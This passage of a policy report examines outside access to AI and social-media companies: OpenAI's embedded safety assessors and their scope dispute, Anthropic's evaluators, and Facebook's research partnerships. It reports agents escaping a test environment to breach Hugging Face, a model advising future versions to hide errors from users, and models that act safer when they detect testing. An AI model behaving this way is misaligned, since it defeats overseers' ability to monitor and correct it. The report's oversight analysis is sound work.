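The agencies defend the narrow agenda by saying it fills a gap. DARPA describes the programme as a complement to commercial work, and NSF quotes its assistant director Erwin Gianchandani as saying the results will ultimately benefit "all Americans". The claim of wide benefit is believable for many of the topics. A hospital also needs to know whether someone has tampered with the training data of its diagnostic system, and any business that uses AI agents would like to know why one failed.

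Still, none of the 15 original challenges covers how chatbots affect the people who talk to them every day. AI Forge has no obvious place for studies of whether a model encourages teenagers to harm themselves or gives worse medical advice in Vietnamese. A defence agency has good reasons to leave such questions to others, but AI Forge therefore cannot replace civilian funding for safety research, even though NSF helps to lead the programme.

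Another concern is that companies helped set the agenda. The 15 challenges include the study of deception, data poisoning and failures that current tests miss, so the list does not look like an attempt to protect the companies from criticism. However, the agencies have not published what each participant proposed at the workshop, so outsiders cannot know whether a company objected to a topic missing from the final list.

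A company could gain more from influencing the tests. DARPA tells companies that AI Forge will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems, which presumably includes the tools and standards that buyers use to check those systems. One of the original challenges is to develop measures of robustness credible enough to support official certification. If a company helps decide what such a test measures and later submits its own model, it could steer the test away from that model's weaknesses without falsifying any result.

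Competition between the companies offers some protection against this, because one company might object if a rival tried to exclude a problem that affected only that rival's model. The companies would have less reason to object to a test that was easy for all of them to pass. The open-source rule is more useful here, because researchers outside the forum could examine the test and add the cases it omits. They would still need access to the models to find out whether those cases matter.

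## Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff would work inside the company and study its unreleased models. All four are specialist organisations that test and analyse AI systems, not universities, and no funding agency takes part. The agreements promise far deeper access than NAIRR or the Alignment Project offers academics. But OpenAI is the only other party to each agreement, so no outside body can settle a disagreement about what that access includes, and one such disagreement became public within three weeks.

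### What led to the agreements

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated. OpenAI gave them two days on site, later extended to six, as reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

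Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Developers use their models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do damage in that time, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo therefore wanted "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work within a company and have the same access as an employee.

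In September, Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Later that month, leaders of both companies and other developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to independent external auditors, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

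OpenAI's promise under the accord is different from Altman's pledge. In its November announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the agreements to the accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. A company could keep that promise without giving anyone an employee's access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and he suspects the company is retreating from it.

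### The four assignments

Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. An assessor who can query several checkpoints may be able to see when an unwanted behaviour began.

The table summarises the terms that OpenAI, the assessors and journalists have described. The publication terms listed for METR are those OpenAI gave for the whole programme.

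| Assessor | Question | Access | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Four months, with six people | Two public reports, from which OpenAI can have confidential information removed |
| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did OpenAI's own checks miss? | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run | Not reported | Public, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
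| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good enough, and do they cover enough? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | Six weeks | Public, except for results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, and how can OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with few details | Not reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

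OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their first study with one of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. When OpenAI made the announcement, it and METR had provisionally agreed on a second study, of the systems OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour, but had not settled its scope.

### Who chose the questions, and who pays

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that models do not attempt this even in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. These claims probably came from Apollo. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists a post it had published on 1 October about four claims that every safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough)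 must make about such behaviour.

METR can decide what to look for and how, but only within the one training run. It had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed study is smaller. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company.

Goodfire's assignment is closer to technical help than to an outside check, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A funding agency would normally want to know about such an offer before choosing a reviewer, although the offer would not show that Goodfire's findings are biased.

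Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A rule might, for example, require staff to cut off internet access before they test an agent's hacking skills. If the agent tried to escape during the test, a study of the model's training might explain why, but it would not show whether staff had followed the rule.

OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests, but neither ITPro nor Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, mentions whether OpenAI also pays the assessors a fee. An assessor that relies on a fee from OpenAI has more to lose by refusing poor terms than one with its own funding.

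### What Apollo may see and publish

Apollo's terms are the best documented, and they give its researchers far more access than any paying customer gets. The researchers can see relevant code and datasets, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available record of the model's reasoning. They can also send their own questions to intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

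Access to training records could reveal things that a test of the finished product would miss. UA.News reports an example from OpenAI's own research, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider with the training records could look for the point where this began and check whether the scoring system had rewarded it.

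The access covers only the claims, models and periods on which Apollo and OpenAI agree. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property or because providing it is technically infeasible, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them.

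This last rule could discourage staff from raising a problem. An engineer who thinks her manager ignored a warning may not want to tell Apollo if the company will hear about the conversation first. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request an official statement about anything they learn informally.

The assessors also have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that this was a serious omission and that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Assessors cannot request documents about a problem they don't know exists.

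Apollo's reports will cover its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot.

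Apollo's agreement limits the grounds on which OpenAI can ask for changes and lets readers learn when something is missing. These terms are better than some that OpenAI's assessors have accepted before. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post.

A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo could confirm this from the monitoring records, but only if August is within the agreed period. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could not report what the engineer said, but it could report the refusal and explain how it limits the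 conclusions.

### The dispute over scope

Apollo accepted the agreement as a first step towards broader rights, although it had said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

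Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Chen added that he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking. Another OpenAI employee replied that the "part" in question was the complete training run of a frontier model called GPT-Next, according to the Arabic news report *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (Elbadil, 2026).

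Both descriptions may be accurate. A complete run of a new frontier model provides a lot of important evidence, but it is only one run. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI meant to provide more later. However, the list in OpenAI's announcement was already for the first stage of Apollo's work, and it included "selected public and unreleased models" as well as monitoring systems and the behaviours they had flagged. If Apollo has access only to one model's training, it has less than OpenAI announced. Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo that Faisal quotes, and judged the access insufficient to assess Apollo's four claims.

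The full agreement and a list of what Apollo had received would settle most of this. Without them, outsiders have only the two sides' accounts. The talks had not ended when Faisal reported on them on 5 December, so OpenAI could still widen the access.

OpenAI has also defended the programme as a whole. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were receiving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says its rules balance access against security and confidentiality. The concern about security is reasonable, because each additional person with access to a company's code and unreleased models increases the risk that these could leak.

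Security does not explain all the limits, though. It may be a good reason to keep model weights on OpenAI's own machines, but it is a weaker reason to restrict which colleagues a vetted assessor may talk to in the same building. Altman also pledged "employee-like access" when the need for confidentiality was already obvious.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also consider the programme a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that in his last week he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for access that Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer. All three have their own dispute with OpenAI,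 so their view of its motives warrants some caution, but Balesni's description of piecemeal negotiation fits the terms that Apollo and OpenAI have published.

### How a narrow scope can prevent a conclusion

Suppose a developer carried out five large training runs in a year, and there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them taught a model to hide its mistakes. An assessor examines one run, chosen at random, and is certain to notice the problem if it is there. She finds nothing, and the developer publishes her report unchanged.

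Her report provides little reassurance. If one run was bad, she had only a 20% chance of picking it, so she would have found nothing 80% of the time anyway. The probability that one of the five runs was bad therefore falls only from 50% to about 44%. In general, if *p* is the probability of a problem beforehand and *s* is the share of runs examined, the probability after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

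If she had examined four of the five runs, the probability would have fallen to about 17%. If the developer knew which run was bad and steered her away from it, the probability would stay at 50% even after a clean result.

A narrow study can still uncover a problem. A single clear case of subversion during internal use would disprove the claim that models have never attempted it. But an assessor can support that claim only after looking at most of the places where an attempt could have occurred. With narrow access, she can report only that there is a problem or that she cannot tell whether one exists. Narrow access also makes her less likely to find a problem if there is one.

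The four claims also require different evidence. Records of one model's training could help Apollo find out whether that training encouraged subversion. They would not show what other models did when OpenAI's staff used them for everyday work, which is the subject of the third claim. To assess that claim, Apollo would need records from internal use and would have to know which uses OpenAI's monitors do not cover.

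Tests cannot fully replace these records, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave more safely than usual. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in every evaluation but act differently once in use.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's assessments of commercial models. Its February 2026 entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 says that Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment. The entry gives no reason, so it is not evidence that Anthropic restricted access, but it shows that an assessor can finish its involvement with a model without telling the public whether the model is safe.

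Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that little time, limited information and limited model access can all make an outside evaluation less rigorous and reduce confidence in its results. The Hugging Face investigators had six days at OpenAI, which was too little time to read the material themselves. Greenblatt later wrote that the AI agents they used instead often left out key details or were wrong.

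However, there is a good argument for starting small, because six people cannot study everything OpenAI does in four months and might do it all badly if they tried. A thorough study of the company's newest and most capable model could be more useful than a quick look at ten older ones, provided the assessors limit their claims to what they had access to. With the records of one run, Apollo might be able to check the claim that "the training of GPT-Next did not reward subversion", but not the broader claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use".

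A company can therefore agree to a broad question, provide narrow evidence, and let the assessor truthfully publish that she could not reach a conclusion. This may also happen by accident, since OpenAI could have underestimated how much evidence the four claims require. Apollo's right to describe its limits helps either way, because readers will at least know not to treat a lack of findings as a sign of safety.

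### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic has said its embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as the first, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reported in October that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

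On paper, this access is closer to an employee's than what OpenAI's assessors received. But Accenture has a stronger financial reason to please its host. The two companies have run a joint business group since their partnership began in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

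Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. It is also too early to compare results, because Anthropic made its promises before OpenAI's pilot began, and the dispute at OpenAI arose only once there were terms to interpret.

Both companies made their commitments voluntarily and can narrow them. A law could set a minimum. AVERI, led by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, argues that a credible audit requires deep and secure access to non-public information. It endorsed an Illinois bill that the governor has since signed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes such access as becoming a legal obligation. A legal obligation would still need a precise definition of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators,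 but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what that means in practice.

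## Academics and Facebook's data

Most of the AI pilots are too recent to judge by their published research. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, has a longer record of working with academics, and it too held something that researchers could not get elsewhere. In Social Science One, which began in 2018, foundations paid for the research and Facebook provided data on what its users saw and shared. In a study of the 2020 US election, professors and Meta's own researchers ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Both arrangements led to published papers that other scientists have had time to check for faults. An outside observer also followed the election study for three years.

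### The design of Social Science One

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. Within days Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, were working on a research partnership with Facebook.

King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, argue that a company will not let anyone both see all its data and publish without its approval. Employees and consultants who see the data need permission to publish, and outside academics, who don't need permission, cannot see the data. They therefore divided the work between two groups. A commission of senior professors would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data Facebook held and give up the right to publish anything based on it. Other academics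 would then apply for particular datasets and publish their findings freely.

Eight foundations with different political leanings, including the Democracy Fund and the Charles Koch Foundation, jointly funded the grants. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a nonprofit, organised the expert reviews. The commission made the final choice of projects, because only its members knew which topics Facebook had ruled out, such as those that touched on trade secrets or current lawsuits. Facebook had no say over reviewers or projects, but it agreed to the general topic (the effect of social media on democracy and elections) and appointed the first co-chairs together with the foundations.

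The commission also had a duty to tell the public, without asking Facebook, if the company failed to provide what it had promised. Apollo Research later obtained a similar right from OpenAI.

### Twenty months for one dataset

The main dataset was to cover web addresses (URLs) that people had shared on Facebook, with figures on who had seen, clicked and shared each one. King and Persily expected its preparation to take two months. In April 2019 the SSRC awarded the first grants to more than 60 researchers at 30 institutions in 11 countries, according to Facebook's *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy* (2019). The full data had not arrived, but Facebook had a reduced version with about 32 million links. Social Science One said this version contained only figures on how often people had shared each link publicly. Researchers could not use it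 to find out how many people had seen a false story, or how old those people were.

By August 2019 the SSRC had selected 83 scholars, but they had only part of the data they had been told to expect, and some could not complete their research. That month the foundations recommended closing the project if Facebook did not deliver the data by 30 September, Nelson (2019) announced in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*. The SSRC stopped reviewing new proposals but promised to pay existing grants in full, whether or not Facebook delivered the data.

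Facebook missed the deadline, and some of the foundations began to withdraw. In December, Social Science One's European advisers and both co-chairs published a protest calling the situation "untenable". They asked Facebook to commit to the project at the company's highest level. They also asked public authorities to help set up independent checks of platform data, because all findings depended on trust that the companies had supplied complete and accurate figures.

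The full dataset was released in February 2020, twenty months after the work began. King and Persily write in their announcement, *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, that they spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over privacy law. Facebook sometimes argued that European law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented academics from analysing data on individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that it was Facebook that had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

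The peer review had worked as planned, but it made little difference while the researchers had no data to analyse. The partners also had no effective way to pressure Facebook. The commission complained in public. The foundations could withdraw their money, but it went to the researchers, so withdrawing it would have hurt them more than the company. A funding agency that pays academics to study an AI model would be in the same position if the developer delivered the model late.

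### Noise in the numbers

To satisfy its own reading of the law, Facebook released the data with differential privacy. This technique adds random noise to figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's actions are included. Formally, take two datasets that differ only in one person's records. A procedure is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *S*,

P(result from the first dataset is in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result from the second dataset is in *S*)

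and the same holds with the datasets exchanged. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about the person, and the more noise the procedure needs. Some versions also allow a small probability of exceeding this limit.

If the noise typically adds or removes 2,000 views, it hardly affects the figure for a link with ten million views. But if 1,500 people in a small group saw a link, the published figure could easily be negative. King and Persily acknowledged that the noise would prevent researchers from answering some valid questions about small groups.

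Noise can also make a real relationship look weaker. A researcher might use the number of views to predict how many people report a link as false. If the true numbers of views have variance *V* and the added noise has variance *N*, the slope she estimates will be about *V* / (*V* + *N*) times the true slope. If *N* is a quarter of *V*, she would find only about 80% of the real effect. In research on whether a platform causes harm, this error can favour the company. King and his colleagues published statistical methods and free software to correct the bias, although no correction can restore all the precision that the noise removes.

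### Half the users were missing

In September 2021 Facebook admitted to a much larger problem. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reports that the US figures covered only about half of Facebook's American users, those who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Facebook had told researchers that the data included everyone. *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (ETCentric, 2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, noticed the error. He had been among the advisers who asked for independent checks in 2019. By the time he found the error, researchers had been using the data for 19 months, and King said that dozens of papers relied on it.

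One team measured how the error affected its results. Jennifer Allen and three colleagues had just published an article on another weakness of the dataset, which left out links that people had shared publicly fewer than 100 times. False stories tend to attract more public shares than other links with similar numbers of views, so the omission made them look more common than they were. In the dataset, 10% of clicks went to fake news, compared with 2.5% in a separate panel of internet users, a fourfold overstatement. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculation with corrected figures and found a share of 7%, about three times the panel's figure.

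The main conclusion of Allen's team still held, and the mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, which makes deliberate manipulation unlikely. But the team was lucky that its question depended so little on the missing users. Researchers comparing political with apolitical Americans would have had to start again. Expert reviewers could not have caught the error in any of the papers, because they saw only what Facebook had supplied.

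### The election study

Facebook offered academics much closer cooperation in 2020. King and Persily recommended two professors to lead the outside team, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 others from the members of Social Science One. Nobody outside that group could apply. Some of those chosen had criticised Facebook for years, but the company already knew the people it would be working with.

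Meta paid for the study. The professors took no money from the company and used their own institutions' resources for research assistants and a public relations firm. They controlled the study's design, its interpretation and the final wording of the papers, and one of them was always the lead author. Meta could refuse anything it thought would endanger users' privacy or break the law.

These details come largely from Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin whom Facebook had invited to observe the project. In an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he says he had access to emails, drafts and journal reviews. He also attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews.

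The team pre-registered its studies, meaning that it recorded its hypotheses and planned analyses in a dated document before collecting the data. This makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Suppose a study measures 20 unrelated attitudes, none of which has changed. By the usual standard of statistical significance, each has a 5% chance of appearing to change anyway, so the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader with the original plan can see that the study had 20 measures and discount a single striking result. The plan also prevents a company from quietly dropping a measure on which its product did badly.

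Facebook (2020) presented this as proof that it and the researchers could not hide any results. But they planned to release each plan only when the corresponding paper appeared, so outsiders could not use the plans to identify overdue results. Researchers can also depart from a plan. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that one of the election papers disclosed three dozen departures. Readers still have to judge whether each one was justified.

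### The chronological-feed experiment

Facebook and Instagram use algorithms to decide which posts a person sees first. Many critics blame these algorithms for political polarisation, because posts that make people angry also get a lot of reactions. Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues tested this idea in a July 2023 paper in *Science*. They replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first.

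The experiment included about 23,400 Facebook users and 21,400 Instagram users, all consenting adults in the United States. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the chronological feed while the rest kept the normal one. Participants let the researchers record their activity on the platform and answered up to five surveys about their views on political issues, their dislike of the other party's supporters (affective polarisation), their knowledge of the news and whether they had voted.

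Iyer (2023) summarises the effects of the treatment on what people saw and how they behaved in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Participants spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the proportion of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and uncivil content fell by almost half. The proportion of posts from sources that Facebook classed as untrustworthy rose by more than two-thirds. Yet the researchers found no statistically significant difference in polarisation, political knowledge or voting.

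The algorithm may still affect politics despite this result. The chronological feed removed insults but added unreliable sources, and these changes could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions. Users also kept the same friends, many of whom still chose what to share from an algorithmic feed. Three months is a short time to undo the effects of years of use, and people are unlikely to soften towards their opponents during a bitter election. Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same, but suggested the study's short duration and people's other sources of news as possible reasons, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

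The participants were also unusual. Meta showed 14.6 million people an invitation to a related experiment on reshared posts, and 1.3% of them agreed to take part. Those who kept their normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who were under-represented, using information such as predicted ideology and number of friends. This weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as willingness to be monitored.

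The project's other experiments produced similar results. The table also includes two later ones, from *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* and a 2026 paper in *Science Advances*.

| Change for the treated group | Length | Effect on attitudes and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Three months | None detected |
| No reshared posts (Facebook) | Three months | None on polarisation; less knowledge of the news |
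| About a third less content from like-minded sources (Facebook) | Three months | None on eight measures |
| No political advertisements | Six weeks | None detected |
| No posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged | Three months | None on ten measures for each platform |

### Where to set the bar for a harmful effect

Whether an experiment finds an effect also depends on the statistical standard. In another part of the project, researchers paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to the finding that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. A difference that large would arise by chance only 1.5% of the time, so on its own it would have passed the usual 5% test. After correcting for the large number of outcomes, the researchers got a figure of 7.6% and treated the result as not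 significant.

The correction is good practice because it guards against false alarms, as explained above. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta has been less strict when studying the benefits of its products. One internal study of well-being accepted results at a 10% threshold, which the Trump result would have met even after the correction. Their comparison shows how a company could make its products look harmless, without misreporting any number, by testing for harms more strictly than for benefits, though it does not show that the election team chose the wrong standard.

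### Independence by permission

Wagner judged the research rigorous, ethical and trustworthy but did not think others should copy the arrangement. He called it "independence by permission", because the professors were free only within limits Meta had set.

Some of the professors wanted to invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation. Meta allowed them to switch off or alter existing features, but not to design anything that would need new engineering. The project could therefore test the effect of removing the algorithm, but not of replacing it with a better one.

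The professors never had the raw data on individual users. Meta's researchers ran the analyses, sometimes with a professor watching on a shared screen, and the outside team checked the code. To get the data, the professors would have had to become temporary Meta employees, which they refused to do in order to stay independent.

The academics could not always find out what data they were missing. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and was told it couldn't have them. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all, since another team in the project was working with some. Wagner did not know whether this was a misunderstanding, but former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and would probably not volunteer anything more.

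Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they privately expected to show the smallest effects. The professors agreed, and there were innocent reasons for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and leading journals like them. But the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame, while a broad study of how information spread on the platform came out later. An AI developer that could choose the order of publication could influence early coverage in the same way.

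Meta described the arrangement more favorably. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the professors had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout" and that Meta could not restrict their findings. Wagner's account supports the claim about findings but not the claim of operational independence, since Meta held the data and could refuse study designs. Clegg quotes Wagner's summary of the results but omits Wagner's view that the project should not serve as a model.

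Clegg also claimed that the papers added to evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had said they did, and that parts of the statement went beyond the evidence. The journal *Science* objected as well. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers, and held it back only after Stroud and Tucker protested. Their control over the papers' wording did not extend to how the company presented the results.

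Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that people involved in the project, including professors, valued the access highly but warned against using the project as a model for future collaborations.

### Facebook changed the feed during the experiment

In September 2024, *Science* published *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, in which Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes around the election. These "break-glass" measures slowed the spread of viral content and tightened the moderation of inflammatory posts, according to Jackson (2024) in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Guess and his colleagues had compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that changed halfway through their experiment, and their paper did not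 mention the change. Neither Wagner's observation nor pre-registration had brought this problem to light.

Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect from the Social Science One dataset. They used an independent website's ratings to classify more than a thousand news outlets by trustworthiness, then counted how often users viewed links to each. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, the untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months.

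Guess and his colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much of that gap the emergency measures could explain. Set the chronological feed's share at 100, so that the algorithmic feed averaged 59.1 over the 91 days of the experiment. Suppose its share was *x* for the first 40 days and fell by 24% on 3 November for the remaining 51. Then

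*x* = 59.1 × 91 / (40 + 51 × 0.76) ≈ 68

On these assumptions, Facebook's ordinary algorithm showed people about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, rather than 41%. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because Bagchi and colleagues measured untrustworthiness differently, the measures may also have affected the chronological feed, and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the drop.

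The criticism matters more for the conclusions people drew from the study. The experiment could not show that Facebook's usual algorithm leaves attitudes unchanged, because participants did not have that algorithm for more than half of the period. The original paper had included a general warning that its results might differ under another ranking system. Its authors answered the criticism in a letter that *Science* published alongside it. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Even so, Bagchi and colleagues write that the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures remain unknown.

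*Science* added an editorial to make sure that readers of the original paper saw the problem, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare what happened to fitting filters on a factory's chimneys only while someone measures the pollution. The comparison is unfair if it suggests that Meta meant to influence the study, since the company had an obvious separate reason to restrain rumours of voter fraud. But the motive doesn't change the effect on the measurement. Meta had no duty even to record when it changed the system under study, although the professors had to commit to their methods in advance.

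Meta neither reviewed nor took part in the work of Bagchi and colleagues, who had access to the URLs dataset under an ordinary data-sharing agreement. Social Science One had delivered the dataset late, with noise and a serious error, but outsiders could use it to check a study that Meta had helped to run. Such checks are becoming harder, because by the time of their paper Facebook had not updated the dataset since 2022.

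### The latest paper, and studies without the company

The election project was still producing results in July 2026. In the *Science Advances* paper, Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and 29 co-authors, 12 of them current or former Meta employees, studied exposure to sources that Meta's fact-checking partners had flagged at least twice. These sources made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of users received almost 80% of the content from them. Removing the sources from people's feeds for three months changed none of the attitudes measured.

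In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, describes the paper as good science but warns against reading too much into it. The experiment removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, from feeds that the emergency measures had already cleaned. Sources that the fact-checkers had missed counted as trustworthy. By one estimate, unflagged misleading material about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged material.

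The delay has also made the paper less useful for policy. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in April 2025, so it could no longer carry out the intervention there.

Some researchers now run feed experiments without asking the platform. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) developed a method that reorders a participant's feed as it loads. They tested it on X, formerly Twitter, with 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, and changing how prominently these appeared altered affective polarisation. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that another independent study found that X's algorithm moved users' opinions to the right. The researchers in that study suspected that switching an algorithm off has little effect because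 it has already lastingly changed users' behaviour.

These results show that a company's cooperation is not always necessary. This is of limited help to AI safety researchers, because an outsider can reorder posts on a user's screen but cannot change a closed model's weights. The results don't show that Meta's involvement produced the earlier null findings, because the platform, the year and the treatments were all different.

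### Access by law

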